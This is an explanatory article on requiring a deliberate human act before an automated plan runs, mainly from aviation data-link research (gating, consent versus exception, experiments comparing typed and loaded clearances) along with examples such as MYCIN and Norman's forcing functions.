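# Requiring a Deliberate Human Act Before an Automated Plan Is Carried Out

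## How a computer's plan reaches execution

Some automated systems can propose a plan but cannot carry it out until a person presses a key, confirms a change, or copies the plan into another machine. A visible, deliberate step of this kind is called an overt act. It gives the operator a chance to notice that the plan is wrong for the situation, which the computer may be unable to detect. It also takes time and attention, and an operator who has to retype a plan will sometimes mistype it. Most of the direct research on this tradeoff comes from airliner cockpits. Much of it dates from the late 1980s and the 1990s, when American agencies were preparing to send air traffic control instructions to aircraft as text.

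Suppose an airliner is cruising with thunderstorms off to one side of its route, and a controller on the ground needs to move it away from other traffic. Planning software shows a route that avoids the traffic, and the controller sends it to the aircraft as a text message, but the route runs through one of the storms. Nothing has malfunctioned: the waypoints exist, the aircraft can fly the turns, and no other traffic is in the way. The route is an unsuitable plan because it is valid by the computer's rules but wrong for the actual weather.

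The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) asked whether controllers' planning tools would account for hazards such as weather, which controllers normally consider. It also suggested that a controller might begin to accept a tool's suggestions without thinking through their implications. At MIT, Hahn and Hansman (1992) included routes into bad weather among their test messages to see whether airline pilots would notice, in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*.

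A controller's message goes through several steps before the aircraft turns. A clearance is an instruction or permission from air traffic control to fly a given route, height or speed. Traditionally, the controller speaks the clearance over the radio and the pilot repeats it aloud, in a readback, so that both can check it. Data link sends the clearance as text instead. The pilot reads it on a cockpit display and answers with a keypress, normally "wilco", short for "will comply".

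Wilco is only a reply, so the new route still has to get from the message into the flight management system (FMS), the aircraft computer that stores the route and can steer the autopilot along it. Loading the route places it in the FMS as a pending change. The aircraft continues on the old route until the pilot executes the change, which makes the new route active and turns the aircraft. Before executing, the pilot can review the loaded route and discard it without affecting the aircraft's path.

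### Why designers wanted to skip the typing

Data link was meant to relieve radio congestion and reduce mishearing. A controller may share a single channel with 20 or 25 aircraft, and one analysis cited by the National Research Council put the airlines' losses from communication delays at more than $300 million a year. Pilots and controllers also tend to hear what they expect to hear. Readback doesn't always catch these errors, because the controller expects to hear the clearance repeated correctly and may miss a changed word. Text stays on the screen as the controller sent it, and Shingledecker and Talotta, whose analysis the panel cites, estimated that this could remove about 45 percent of communication errors between ground and air. Data link was slower than voice, though. Early studies measured around 20 seconds from sending a message to receiving its acknowledgment, compared with around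 10 by voice, and later simulations measured about 15 seconds for data link.

Text on a screen does not help much with the last step if the pilot then has to copy a string of waypoints into the flight management system (FMS) by hand. Copying takes the pilot's eyes off the instruments and the window, and can lead to typing or selection errors. Gating removes the copying by passing the contents of the message directly into the FMS. Rehmann (1997), in *Human Factors Recommendations for Airborne Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Systems*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommended gating because it would reduce both workload and programming errors. In one of the studies reviewed, by Waller in 1992, pilots needed 25 percent less time to handle a clearance with gating than with ordinary voice radio and manual entry.

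### Three levels of gating

The National Research Council panel described gating at three levels of automation. At the lowest level, the pilot reads the storm route, presses wilco ("will comply") and then types the route into the flight management system. At the middle level, pressing wilco both sends the reply and loads the route. At the highest level, the route loads automatically when it arrives and changes the aircraft's path unless the pilot intervenes.

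The panel weighed the benefits of gating in general against a few worries, rather than scoring each level separately. Both the benefits and the worries apply more to some levels than to others. Typing has the disadvantages already described, and the panel found fairly wide agreement among pilots that gating would reduce their workload and keystroke errors. In typing's favor, the panel thought that a pilot who enters a route by hand evaluates it more carefully. In its general recommendations, the National Research Council similarly advises that when a computer narrows the choice to a single preferred action, the operator carry out that action manually or by voice, since this encourages a review of the computer's recommendation.

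The panel feared that a wilco key that also loads would make pilots complacent, so that they drifted towards accepting messages more or less automatically. Pilots in one simulation had not reported any loss of awareness with gating, but the panel pointed out that pilots' reports of their awareness can differ from their actual awareness. The panel was also somewhat worried about the plain wilco key, because a pilot could see the message he expected to see and press the key without considering what it implied. It wrote that nobody had examined this.

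The panel named no advantage for self-loading routes beyond those of gating in general, and it recommended without qualification that "Loading must be accomplished by an active choice by the pilot." It foresaw pilots losing track of what the messages contained. The recommendation was more a warning about possible future designs than an objection to an actual proposal. Six years earlier, Hahn and Hansman had observed that every proposed system would require the pilot's authorization before the aircraft flew a new clearance.

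The panel also objected to an arrangement between the middle and highest levels, in which the route loads automatically and the pilot only has to activate it. Although this still requires an overt act, the panel called it "a clear invitation to complacency". Later practice may have moved in that direction. Aviation Today (2016) reports that in the FAA's Data Comm service for departure clearances, a changed route uploads automatically to the aircraft, and the pilot must then accept it.

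The panel also warns about systems that offer several gating modes. A pilot may believe that wilco has loaded a route when it has not. The controller and pilot then both expect a turn, but the aircraft flies straight on.

The panel based these worries on general experience with reliable automation, where complacency is well documented, and not on counts of bad clearances that pilots had let through. Hahn and Hansman did count them, and their results on typing lean, if anything, the other way.

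sturdier, because it does not depend on how carefully pilots read. It rests on what the aircraft does when the pilot does nothing.

### Consent, exception and the ten-level scale

Engineers call it management by consent when the automation acts only after the operator approves, and management by exception when it acts unless the operator intervenes. Typing the route and loading it with the wilco key are both management by consent, while the self-loading route is management by exception.

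A finer division goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the ten-level version that the National Research Council prints, the human does everything at level 1, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts, ignoring the human. Levels 4 to 7 matter most for the storm route. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human.

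| Gating level | What the pilot does | If the pilot does nothing | Nearest level on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by hand | Presses wilco, then types the route | The old route stays active | 4 |
| Loaded by the wilco key | Presses wilco | The old route stays active | 5 |
| Self-loading | Intervenes, or lets it run | The aircraft takes the new route | 6 |

The levels of gating correspond only roughly to the numbered levels. Levels 4 and 5 differ in who carries out the action, which the panel preferred to treat as a separate question with two answers, manual or automatic. The middle level of gating also does not specify whether the pilot must press a further key to execute the loaded route. The self-loading route belongs at level 6 only if the pilot gets some time before the aircraft turns. If the turn begins at once, level 7 describes it better.

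Requiring consent protects against a bad change but also delays a needed one. Suppose the storm route arrives while the crew is busy with something else. Under consent, the aircraft stays on its old route, clear of the weather, while under exception it turns towards the storm. But the controller sent the new route for a reason, and if the old one leads towards other traffic, that problem remains unsolved until the crew answers.

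### Flight tests of a single-button transfer

In *Flight Tests With a Data Link Used for Air Traffic Control*, Knox and Scanlon (1991) tested the middle level of gating in flight. They used a NASA Boeing 737 with an experimental flight deck in the cabin behind the ordinary one. Six airline crews each flew three routes of about 250 miles, one with voice radio only and two with data link as the main channel and voice as a backup. Urgent messages appeared on a touch screen, and a digitized voice read them out. The crew could touch ROGER to acknowledge a message, UNABLE to decline it, or ROGER/ENTER to acknowledge it and load its contents into the flight management system or the flight guidance system. Messages from the ground could not enter those systems directly.

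Crews liked the combined button. They used it for 86 percent of tactical messages, mainly headings, speeds and altitudes, and answered the rest with a plain ROGER. For messages that assigned one or more of those values, replying and entering the data took an average of 10.7 seconds by data link and 15.6 by voice. When there was only one value to enter, the times were nearly equal, at 10.2 seconds by data link and 10.8 by voice. New routes sent in flight took longer to answer, with an average of 20.9 seconds from sending to reply. Transmission took about 3 of those seconds, so a crew would have had about 18 seconds to spot a thunderstorm before answering.

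Knox and Scanlon counted seven communication errors on the six voice flights and seven on the twelve data link flights. The errors on the voice flights included flying to the wrong waypoint and missing an assigned altitude. All seven errors on the data link flights involved the voice radio, which crews had mistuned or failed to use when they should have. On the voice flights, 46 messages had to be repeated, compared with 12 on the data link flights, all of them voice messages.

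These numbers are small, and they do not separate the button's effect from the text's, because the crews got lasting text and single-touch loading together. Knox and Scanlon credited the text for the drop in errors. The tests also did not measure how well crews caught unsuitable plans, since the messages followed the pattern of a normal airline flight. The 86 percent figure shows that pilots will use such a button, but not how carefully they looked before touching it.

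Several pilots suggested adding a STAND-BY button to tell the controller that they had received a clearance but not yet accepted it. They would have used it to load a new route provisionally and inspect it before agreeing to fly it. In the design they tested, ROGER/ENTER accepted and loaded the route in one touch, so they could inspect the loaded route only after agreeing to fly it. Their proposal resembles the arrangement that the National Research Council panel disliked, because the route is in the FMS before the pilot decides whether to accept it, but in their version the pilot chooses to load it.

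Opinions also differed on what a single button should be allowed to change. Knox and Scanlon's crews were happy to send headings, speeds and altitudes straight to flight guidance. Crews in a 1995 study by van Gent rated that kind of transfer poorly, though they welcomed it for routes. Rehmann also advised against sending those values directly to the mode control panel, where pilots set them for the autopilot. The difficulty is that the two pilots divide their duties, and the one handling messages would in effect be flying the aircraft as soon as he pressed the button.

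### Three kinds of error

Error trapping means stopping an error after someone has made it but before it has consequences. An overt act may trap one kind of error well and another hardly at all, so each kind needs to be considered separately.

The storm route is an unsuitable plan even if it reaches the FMS exactly as the controller sent it, so a perfect readback or transfer won't correct the mistake. Someone has to compare the route with the weather. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives the general reason for keeping a person in that position: neither automation nor its designers can foresee every possibility in a complex environment.

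A correct plan can be altered in transfer. For example, a controller sends a route around a storm, the pilot mishears or mistypes one waypoint, and the aircraft heads into the storm. Knox and Scanlon recorded a similar error over voice radio. Controllers cleared a crew to fly direct to WALAP, a navigation point 16 miles northeast of Wallops airport. The pilot read the clearance back correctly but thought it meant the airport itself, and flew there. Readback could not catch the error because the pilot had misunderstood the words, not misheard them.

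The pilot can also refuse a good plan. If the storm looks closer to the new route than it is, the pilot may answer "unable" to a safe clearance. The controller then has to find another route while the traffic problem remains. Cautious people do make this kind of error. The National Research Council describes field tests of a conflict-prediction tool at the Indianapolis control center, where controllers using the tool ordered fewer maneuvers with no loss of separation. Without it, a cautious controller might move aircraft whose paths were never going to conflict.

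Gating is meant to prevent a plan from being altered in transfer. The pilot cannot mistype a route because he no longer types it. Whether he becomes more or less likely to notice the thunderstorm depends on how he uses the attention that typing used to take.

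## Why a required act can stop an unsuitable plan

In the example, the pilot has to notice the thunderstorm because the planning software has no weather data. The software can't detect the storm by doing more computation on its traffic and waypoint data. Missing data is probably the simplest reason a valid plan can be wrong for the situation.

A computer can also lack the right goal. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised physicians on bacterial infections. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that, for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but its model did not include illness or death. A physician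 would presumably know to treat the diarrhea as well.

Sometimes the designers did not foresee the case. The National Research Council gives the example of an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in June 1994. To level the aircraft off smoothly, its software calculated a fixed table of vertical speeds from the conditions when the level-off mode activated. The flight included a simulated engine failure, and because of its timing, the automation kept flying as though both engines were giving full power. The nose pitched up steeply, and the aircraft lost airspeed and went out of control.

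McCarthy calls programs "brittle" when they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign of reaching their limits. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) traces brittleness to four sources. Designers cannot anticipate every scenario, and they may knowingly use an oversimplified model to save time or money. They may also misjudge how their system will behave in some situations, or make errors in building it. Testing can find some of these faults, but people only write tests for scenarios they have thought of.

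Brittleness does the most harm when the output looks normal. MYCIN was finished before researchers understood the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. It answered the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response", which at least warned the physician that something was missing. But its cholera advice looked like any other recommendation. According to Smith and colleagues, the typical safeguard is to have a person make the final decision.

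### From proposal to keypress

For that safeguard to work on the storm route, the pilot has to take six steps. He notices that a message has arrived, reads it, and pictures where the route would take the aircraft. He then compares that path with the weather on his radar and outside the window, decides whether to accept the route, and presses a key. The National Research Council similarly describes five cognitive stages between an event and an air traffic controller's action.

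A pilot can make a mistake at any earlier step and still press the key. He may read the waypoint names correctly without working out where they lead. The National Research Council notes that Hahn and Hansman found pilots identified inappropriate routes better when a navigation display drew the route than when they received it as text. A list of names may leave too much for the pilot to picture. He may also picture the route correctly but compare it with weather information that is ten minutes old.

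Even a pilot who spots the storm may accept the route if refusing it is too much trouble. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Donald Norman describes a lecture hall whose controls had a setting for showing pictures. When he tried to brighten the room to see someone who had asked a question, the system left that setting, raised the screen and switched off the projector. Similarly, an operator who has to give up a whole plan to change one part of it has a reason to accept the plan unchanged.

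The keypress proves only that the last of the six steps took place. It doesn't show whether the pilot checked the route against his radar or just wanted to clear the message off the screen.

### What the act guarantees and what it makes possible

Requiring the act guarantees that the plan will not take effect while the operator is absent or busy. The Airbus A320, for example, does not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, called this the first instance he knew of management by consent in aircraft automation. If the pilots are busy with something else when the descent is due, the aircraft stays at its altitude, regardless of how carefully they later consider the descent.

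The guarantee matters most when nobody can reverse the plan afterwards. Billings reports that the makers of another airliner, the MD-11, did not fully automate any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

The required act gives the pilot a chance to judge the plan but does not ensure that the pilot does so. Billings argued that consent keeps pilots involved and aware of what the automation is about to do, and gives them a chance to intervene, though he did not present this as a measured effect. He also wrote that consent must be informed, and that researchers still had to learn how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. NASA's *Intervention Strategies* lists trapping errors separately from displays that make a wrong input more obvious. A required keypress holds back the storm route, but the pilot still needs some way to see what is wrong with it.

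Designers have had trouble proving even that an operator is present. Some trains and lawn mowers stop if the operator lets go of a spring-loaded switch. Norman writes that some operators tied the switch down or put a weight on the pedal. Designers responded by requiring medium pressure, repeated presses or answers to queries. Billings expected pilots, too, to resent and bypass tasks that only checked whether they were still in the cockpit. An approval key has a more obvious purpose because the new route depends on it, but this also gives a busy pilot a reason to press it quickly.

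### Approval compared with veto

The guarantee holds only when a plan needs a person's approval to run, as in management by consent. Under management by exception, a plan runs unless someone vetoes it, so it goes ahead if nobody responds.

Suppose a crew receives 1,000 routes, 20 of them unsuitable. The crew gets to 90 percent of the routes in time and recognizes half of the unsuitable ones it considers. Whether the system asks for approval or offers a veto, the crew considers 18 of the unsuitable routes, refuses 9 and lets 9 through. The other 2 arrive while the crew is busy, so they wait under approval but take effect under veto. In total, 9 unsuitable routes take effect under approval and 11 under veto. Approval also delays 98 of the 980 good routes.

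More generally, let *a* be the share of plans that the operator considers in time, and *d* the share of unsuitable plans that he recognizes among those he considers. The share of unsuitable plans that take effect is *a*(1 − *d*) under approval and 1 − *ad* under veto. The difference is 1 − *a*, the share of plans that the operator did not consider in time. The value of *d* affects both totals but not the difference between them. If he considers every plan in time, approval and veto stop the same number of unsuitable plans.

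This assumes that he looks equally carefully under both arrangements, which may not be true. Having to answer could make him look at a plan he would otherwise have let pass, but it could also lead him to answer without looking.

### Intervening too early or too late

A veto also leaves the operator to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem in air traffic control. Planners at the time wanted aircraft to choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping a safe distance from each other, with controllers intervening only in exceptional situations. Dekker and Woods prepared four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot for the proposed rules, then gathered them around a still picture of a future radar screen. The group had to work out what to do when two streams of traffic were crossing and one aircraft,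 which had just reported starting a climb, lost its radio and altitude reporting.

One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once and space them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed. Controlling only the leading aircraft could make things worse, because nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do. A general warning was not much use either, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group never agreed. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything, and another pointed out that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision-avoidance displays.

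Dekker and Woods concluded that management by exception puts controllers in a double bind. Controllers who intervene early have little justification for restricting any aircraft, and have to restrict many because they don't yet know which ones the problem will affect. If they wait for better evidence, the problem grows and they have little time to solve it. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on an automated steel mill in the Netherlands, where supervisors often let faults escalate because they were unsure how stepping in would interfere with the automatic correction.

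Dekker and Woods did not expect training or experience to remove the dilemma. After a late intervention and a close call, controllers may start to step in earlier. But an early intervention leaves no evidence of whether there was a real problem, so they may drift back to waiting. An automatic alarm only moves the decision to whoever sets its threshold, and the alarm typically sounds too early or too late. Dekker and Woods recommended instead that the automation keep the controller informed as a situation becomes harder to handle.

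The study is better evidence that controllers face the dilemma than of how often they get the timing wrong. The participants talked through a still picture with no hard time limit, and nobody measured when they would have stepped in with live traffic.

Requiring approval avoids much of the double bind when there is a single, discrete proposal, such as the storm route. The pilot decides before anything has changed. He does not have to justify taking back control, because he never gave it up, and he can study the radar for a minute while the aircraft flies the old route.

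Requiring approval becomes much less attractive when there are many plans to approve. Dekker and Woods's group considered having every aircraft announce its intentions before maneuvering. One controller objected that he would not care about all those climbs and turns while handling an emergency. Aircraft would only have reported their intentions under that proposal, whereas an approval requirement would also have made him answer each report.

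Approval also covers only the time before execution. Once the new route is active, a storm can move across it, and the pilot then has to notice and intervene, much as under management by exception. For example, a check when the A330's level-off mode activated might have found nothing wrong, because the software had built the fixed table for the conditions at that moment.

### Forcing functions and confirmations

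Norman uses the term forcing function for a design in which failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening. For instance, the driver of a car with an automatic transmission cannot shift out of Park without pressing the brake pedal. Pressing the pedal is itself the precaution, because it keeps the car from rolling away. With an approval key, the precaution is the pilot's judgement of the route, but the key can detect only that he has pressed it.

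A forcing function can interrupt a habit. Norman describes a gate across the stairs at ground level in public buildings, which keeps people fleeing a fire from running on into the basement. The gate obstructs them enough that they realize they are leaving the ground floor, but is not so annoying in ordinary use that people prop it open. An approval key can similarly interrupt a pilot who had assumed that a message was routine.

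Norman is more skeptical of asking people to confirm what they have just requested. By then they are usually certain they want it done, and they tend to think about the action, such as deleting, rather than the particular file. In one of his examples, he tries to close a window of temporary notes without saving, but a different window is active, so the confirmation message refers to that one. He expects the message, confirms without reading it, and loses work he wanted to keep.

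The same message would have helped if he had pressed the wrong keys while typing a capital W. An unexpected question about closing a window would have made him cancel. This error would have been a slip, which Norman's earlier paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines as a proper intention with a result that does not match it. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong. Norman finds warning messages surprisingly ineffective against mistakes.

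Billings reports two cases in which a confirmation message might have helped. Shortly after takeoff, pilots shut off the fuel to both engines of a twin-engine airliner, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controllers. A message about cutting off the fuel would have surprised them. Billings suggests that designers consider forbidding some pilot actions, or at least requiring confirmation for them.

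A pilot who accepts the storm route makes a mistake in Norman's sense, because he accepts it intentionally. But Norman's objection to confirmations applies only partly to that first keypress, because Norman had asked for the window to close, whereas the pilot did not ask for the route and may not have decided on it when the message arrives. The objection applies better to a second prompt asking whether he is sure. A separate key to execute the route has the same weakness unless the pilot has learned something since he accepted it, for example by seeing the loaded route on his map.

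Microsoft's design guidelines suggest replacing routine confirmations with measures such as an undo command. Undo works well for a deleted file, but less well for an aircraft that has already entered a storm. A pilot's nearest equivalent is the option to discard a loaded route before executing it.

### What the operator has to know

A confirmation adds little if the person confirming has no new information. In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii sent the public a false missile alert. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes this as a mistake from the employee's perspective. The US Federal Communications Commission criticized the alert software for using the same screens, wording and confirmation sequence for drills and real alerts. It also objected that one employee could both issue and confirm a real alert. The confirmation sequence therefore didn't help him tell a drill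 from a real alert, or involve anyone else who might have noticed the mistake.

Requiring an overt act adds safety through the operator's judgement only if the operator knows or sees something relevant that the computer lacks. The pilot has a weather radar and a window, and the physician knows that the diarrhea needs treatment. If the pilot had only the list of waypoints and the traffic data, he could repeat the software's checks but could not find the storm. The requirement would still hold back the route through the storm while he was busy, but it would hold back good routes equally.

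McCarthy set a similar condition for MYCIN. He thought it did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether it was ready for physicians. Some thought it would be acceptable if someone kept its database current, while others thought it was not close to usable outside experiments. McCarthy supposed that they disagreed partly about whether physicians could understand the documentation.

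The operator also has to think independently enough of the computer to use what he knows. Smith and colleagues found that a computer's recommendation can influence how people assess a situation if they see it early in their evaluation. A pilot who sees the proposed route first may therefore judge the weather differently from one who has already assessed it himself.

Giving the computer the missing information, where possible, may be better than relying on a keypress. Norman describes a customer who wants to send $1,000 to a Korean bank account but types the amount in won into the dollar field, requesting a transfer of a million dollars. Software that compares the request with his usual transfers can flag it even if he hasn't noticed the error. Similarly, planning software with current weather data could reject the storm route before sending it. The pilot's approval would then matter mainly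 when the software still lacked information, such as that a passenger had fallen ill and needed the nearest airport.

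## Typing a plan in compared with loading it by keypress

If the National Research Council panel was right that pilots evaluate a route more carefully when they type it in, then pilots who load a plan by keypress should save time but accept more unsuitable plans.

Researchers at MIT tested this twice by sending pilots some clearances they should have refused and counting how many they refused with each method.

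Chandra (1989) first attempted this comparison in *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*. Six transport pilots received 60 faulty clearances between them. Some came by voice, and the pilots read them back and typed them in. Others came as text, which the pilots typed in without a readback. The rest appeared as routes on a display, and the automation entered them, also without a readback. Pilots handled clearances much faster with the automation. They also seemed to miss more of the faulty ones, but there were too few to establish a trend.

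Each arrangement had only about 20 faulty clearances, so a single miss changed its score by about five percentage points. Even a larger sample would not have shown whether loading itself made pilots miss more errors, because the pilots whose routes were loaded also saw them drawn on a map and did not read them back.

### What nine pilots caught

Hahn and Hansman built on Chandra's experiment but varied the display separately from the procedure. Clearances arrived by voice, as text or as a drawing. Pilots typed them in or loaded them, with or without reading them back. Typing a clearance meant entering every waypoint and height restriction on a keyboard, while loading it took only two keypresses to approve and execute the change.

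At first, they expected a pilot's awareness to depend on how many times he reviewed a clearance. By their count, a pilot who loaded a clearance without reading it back reviewed it once. Reading it back and typing it each added one review. A pilot who did both, as crews normally did at the time, reviewed it three times, so they expected him to catch the most errors.

The nine subjects were airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 757 and 767, who averaged more than 13,000 flight hours. Each flew ten scenarios in a simulator modeled mainly on those aircraft, while one researcher acted as the other pilot and another as the controller. Each scenario started about 120 nautical miles from a busy airport in the northeastern United States and lasted around 20 minutes. The controller changed the clearance five times in each scenario, and two of the changes were faulty.

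One of the two faulty clearances always sent the aircraft into weather visible on its radar display, much like the storm route. A pilot who accepted it stayed in the simulated storm until the next clearance took him out. The other contained a routing error. In one scenario, the controller sent a pilot bound for LaGuardia to nearby Teterboro instead and told him to expect runway 6, which exists at Teterboro but not at LaGuardia. In another, the controller cleared a pilot to land on runway 33 left at Baltimore by way of BALTO, a point on the approach to a different runway.

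Some of the routing errors were poor tests because they sent the aircraft on detours that made no sense, which controllers in crowded airspace often do to space out traffic. One pilot said that crews flying into New York "expect anything". Hahn and Hansman left out these 28 cases. After excluding others for reasons such as simulator faults, they had 83 clearances into weather and 52 routing errors to analyze.

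Pilots caught 96 percent of the clearances into weather but only 55 percent of the routing errors, a statistically significant difference. Hahn and Hansman suggest this is because a thunderstorm on the route is always unwelcome, whereas a changed route is a normal part of flying. Controllers also have reasons for their routes that a crew cannot see, so an odd route may not look like an error.

The storm route is therefore the kind of error that pilots caught almost every time. They missed only three clearances into weather, so no procedure could do much better than another. Crews in service would probably catch fewer than 96 percent, because two in five clearances in the study were faulty and every flight included one into bad weather, which gave the pilots good reason to be suspicious.

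The routing errors left more room for a difference between the two methods. Pilots caught 64 percent of them when they loaded the clearance and 42 percent when they typed it, which went against the hypothesis.

### How far to trust the difference

Hahn and Hansman could not confirm this difference statistically. Their percentages work out to roughly 20 of 31 errors caught with loading and 9 of 21 with typing, so four or five more catches with typing would have made the two rates about equal. Treating each error as an independent trial gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 5 points favoring typing to nearly 50 points favoring loading. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the errors came from only nine pilots, and one unusually careful or careless pilot could affect several of them.

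Settling the question would take a much larger experiment. Assuming again that trials are independent, a researcher would need about 80 usable errors with each method to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true difference of this size.

Besides the problem with the sample, the simulator used an ordinary IBM computer keyboard whose layout differed from that of the unit in an aircraft. Hahn and Hansman acknowledged that this may have handicapped the pilots' typing, since they had to hunt for keys they could normally find by habit.

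The mix of displays also differed between the two methods. To save time, Hahn and Hansman tested typing without a readback only with voice clearances, so voice made up half of the typed arrangements but only a third of the loaded ones. Pilots were worst at catching errors in voice clearances, so some of typing's apparent disadvantage may have come from its larger share of them.

Pilots also had only a set interval to object before the next scripted clearance, and a pilot who had not objected by then scored a miss. Hahn and Hansman thought this might lower all the scores equally. But typed clearances took much longer to carry out, so a pilot who was still typing may have had less time to notice a problem.

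All of these problems would tend to make typing look worse than it is, and correcting them might shrink or even reverse the gap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that loading makes pilots better at catching errors. But it also gives no sign of the benefit from typing that the hypothesis predicted.

### What kind of attention typing takes

During the experiment, Hahn and Hansman came to believe that the kind of review matters more than the number of reviews, the opposite of what they had expected.

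The clearance to Teterboro shows why this is plausible. A pilot who types it in has to check that the name on his screen matches the name in the message, but he can do this perfectly and still be heading to the wrong airport. To catch the error, he has to ask why a flight to LaGuardia would be going to Teterboro, or remember which runways LaGuardia has. Typing makes him reread the message, but it doesn't make him take the later steps of picturing the route and comparing it with what he knows.

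Typing may even get in the way of those steps. Hahn and Hansman thought it used attention that a pilot could otherwise spend on where the clearance would take him. Several of their pilots agreed, saying that loading gave them more time to evaluate a new clearance. On average, the pilots rated their awareness higher with loading than with the usual procedure. Such ratings can be wrong, as the National Research Council panel warned, but here the detection rates also tended to be higher with loading.

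There is also evidence for the original hypothesis. *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area* (Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues, 2013) cites a master's thesis, *An examination of data link autoload and message length* (Logsdon, 1996), as finding that crews may be less likely to notice wrong elements in a clearance when they load it than when they enter it by hand. It also cites the thesis for the claim that loading saves entry time and may reduce pilots' errors. The two findings are compatible, since pilots can make fewer errors themselves while missing more of the errors already in the clearance.

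Logsdon's result and the MIT result could both be right if the two experiments used different kinds of error. Typing draws attention to each item in turn, so it might help a pilot notice a single height or speed that is obviously wrong. It would help less with a route whose waypoints each look normal but lead to the wrong place. This is a guess, but it suggests that experiments comparing typing with loading should plant both kinds of error and score them separately.

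Some experiments measured how well pilots detected wrong elements but did not compare typing with loading. *Flight Deck Procedural Guidelines for Datalink Trajectory Negotiation*, by Mueller and Lozito, reports Boeing 747-400 simulations from 2007 and 2008 that included this measure. The simulator's message system was connected to the FMS. Mueller and Lozito varied how the two pilots divided the work and how the controller's message was put together.

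### The display made a clearer difference

Pilots in Hahn and Hansman's experiment caught 91 percent of all errors when the clearance was drawn, compared with 78 percent when it was text and 76 percent when it was spoken. With a drawn clearance, the new route flashed green and orange on the same map that showed the aircraft's current route and the weather radar, and new heights and speeds flashed on the altimeter and airspeed indicator. This is the experiment's best-supported result about catching errors, and it concerns how clearances were presented rather than how pilots entered them.

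These overall differences were not statistically significant, but the differences in speed were. When the map showed the new route, pilots immediately rejected every clearance into weather, before taking any other action on it. They immediately rejected 52 percent of these clearances when they received them as text and 56 percent when they received them by voice. Showing the route on the map also led to more immediate rejections for routing errors, and pilots caught significantly more of these errors in total than they did by voice.

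Pilots who missed a storm at first nearly always caught it later, after they had accepted the clearance, read it back or entered it into the FMS. The share of storms caught at first did not appear to change with the procedure, and pilots caught nearly all the rest whether they typed the clearance or loaded it, so the chance to notice a storm while typing probably does not explain the later catches. A simpler explanation is that the route appeared on the map once it was in the FMS. Hahn and Hansman also thought it may have helped that pilots could see whether a clearance they had just processed would take them through weather.

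If the storm route arrives as text, a pilot may well accept it on a first reading. His best chance of catching the problem comes when he sees the route drawn over the radar picture, which happens sooner if he loads the route than if he types it in. Catching it then helps only if he can still stop the change, or reverse it before the aircraft gets far.

Some pilots found it hard to understand a whole clearance when the drawing spread its parts across several instruments, and said they could easily overlook details such as a runway change or a height restriction. Text put everything in one place but did little to help them judge the route. Eight of the nine pilots wanted the text and the drawing together.

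### Reading back gave mixed results

A readback also makes the pilot go over a clearance, and it takes less effort than typing. In Hahn and Hansman's experiment, readbacks appeared to help pilots catch routing errors when they loaded the clearance by keypress, but to hinder them when they typed it in. There was too little data for either effect to be statistically reliable.

If the pattern is real, it fits the idea that attention is limited. Hahn and Hansman suggested that a readback might prompt a pilot to look again at a clearance he would otherwise load without much scrutiny. A pilot who has to type is already busy, and a readback may just add to his workload. But with only 52 errors spread over four procedures, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

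When asked at the end to rank the procedures, most pilots put loading without a readback first, but their scores for it varied more than for any other procedure. Every pilot ranked loading with a readback first or second. All of them wanted a readback when the clearance came by voice. There is less to mishear when it comes as text or a drawing, so any benefit of a readback would have to come from the pilot checking the clearance a second time. Hahn and Hansman noted that a pilot could do this by reading the clearance aloud to the other pilot, without using the radio. They recommended keeping some form of readback when pilots load clearances, but called for more research.

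### Whether loading saves time

If typing doesn't clearly help pilots to catch unsuitable plans, the time it takes is harder to justify. The evidence that loading is faster is also less clear than one might expect.

*Flight deck benefits of integrated data link communication* (Waller, 1992) compared two complete ways of handling a clearance in a NASA simulator. In one, airline pilots received the clearance by voice and entered it by hand. In the other, it arrived by data link, and the co-pilot started an automatic transfer that sent each item to the right system, such as the navigation system or the radio. The 25 percent saving that Rehmann reports comes from this study.

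The comparison has the same drawback as Knox and Scanlon's flight tests, because the pilots with automatic entry also had data link instead of voice. They may have saved some of the time because they didn't have to listen to a clearance and write it down, a task that several of Hahn and Hansman's pilots gave as a reason voice was slow. Waller's result is good evidence that the complete system was faster, but it doesn't show how much of the time was saved by loading.

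Later experiments compared loading with typing when both kinds of clearance arrived by data link. *Human factors investigation of manual and loadable data comm messages in NextGen* (Letsu-Dake, Ball and Pepitone, 2013) describes a Honeywell experiment that gave five Boeing 777 crews a mixture of the two. The difference in response time was not statistically significant. The average was 36.7 seconds after outliers were removed, and every response came within two minutes. With only five crews, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

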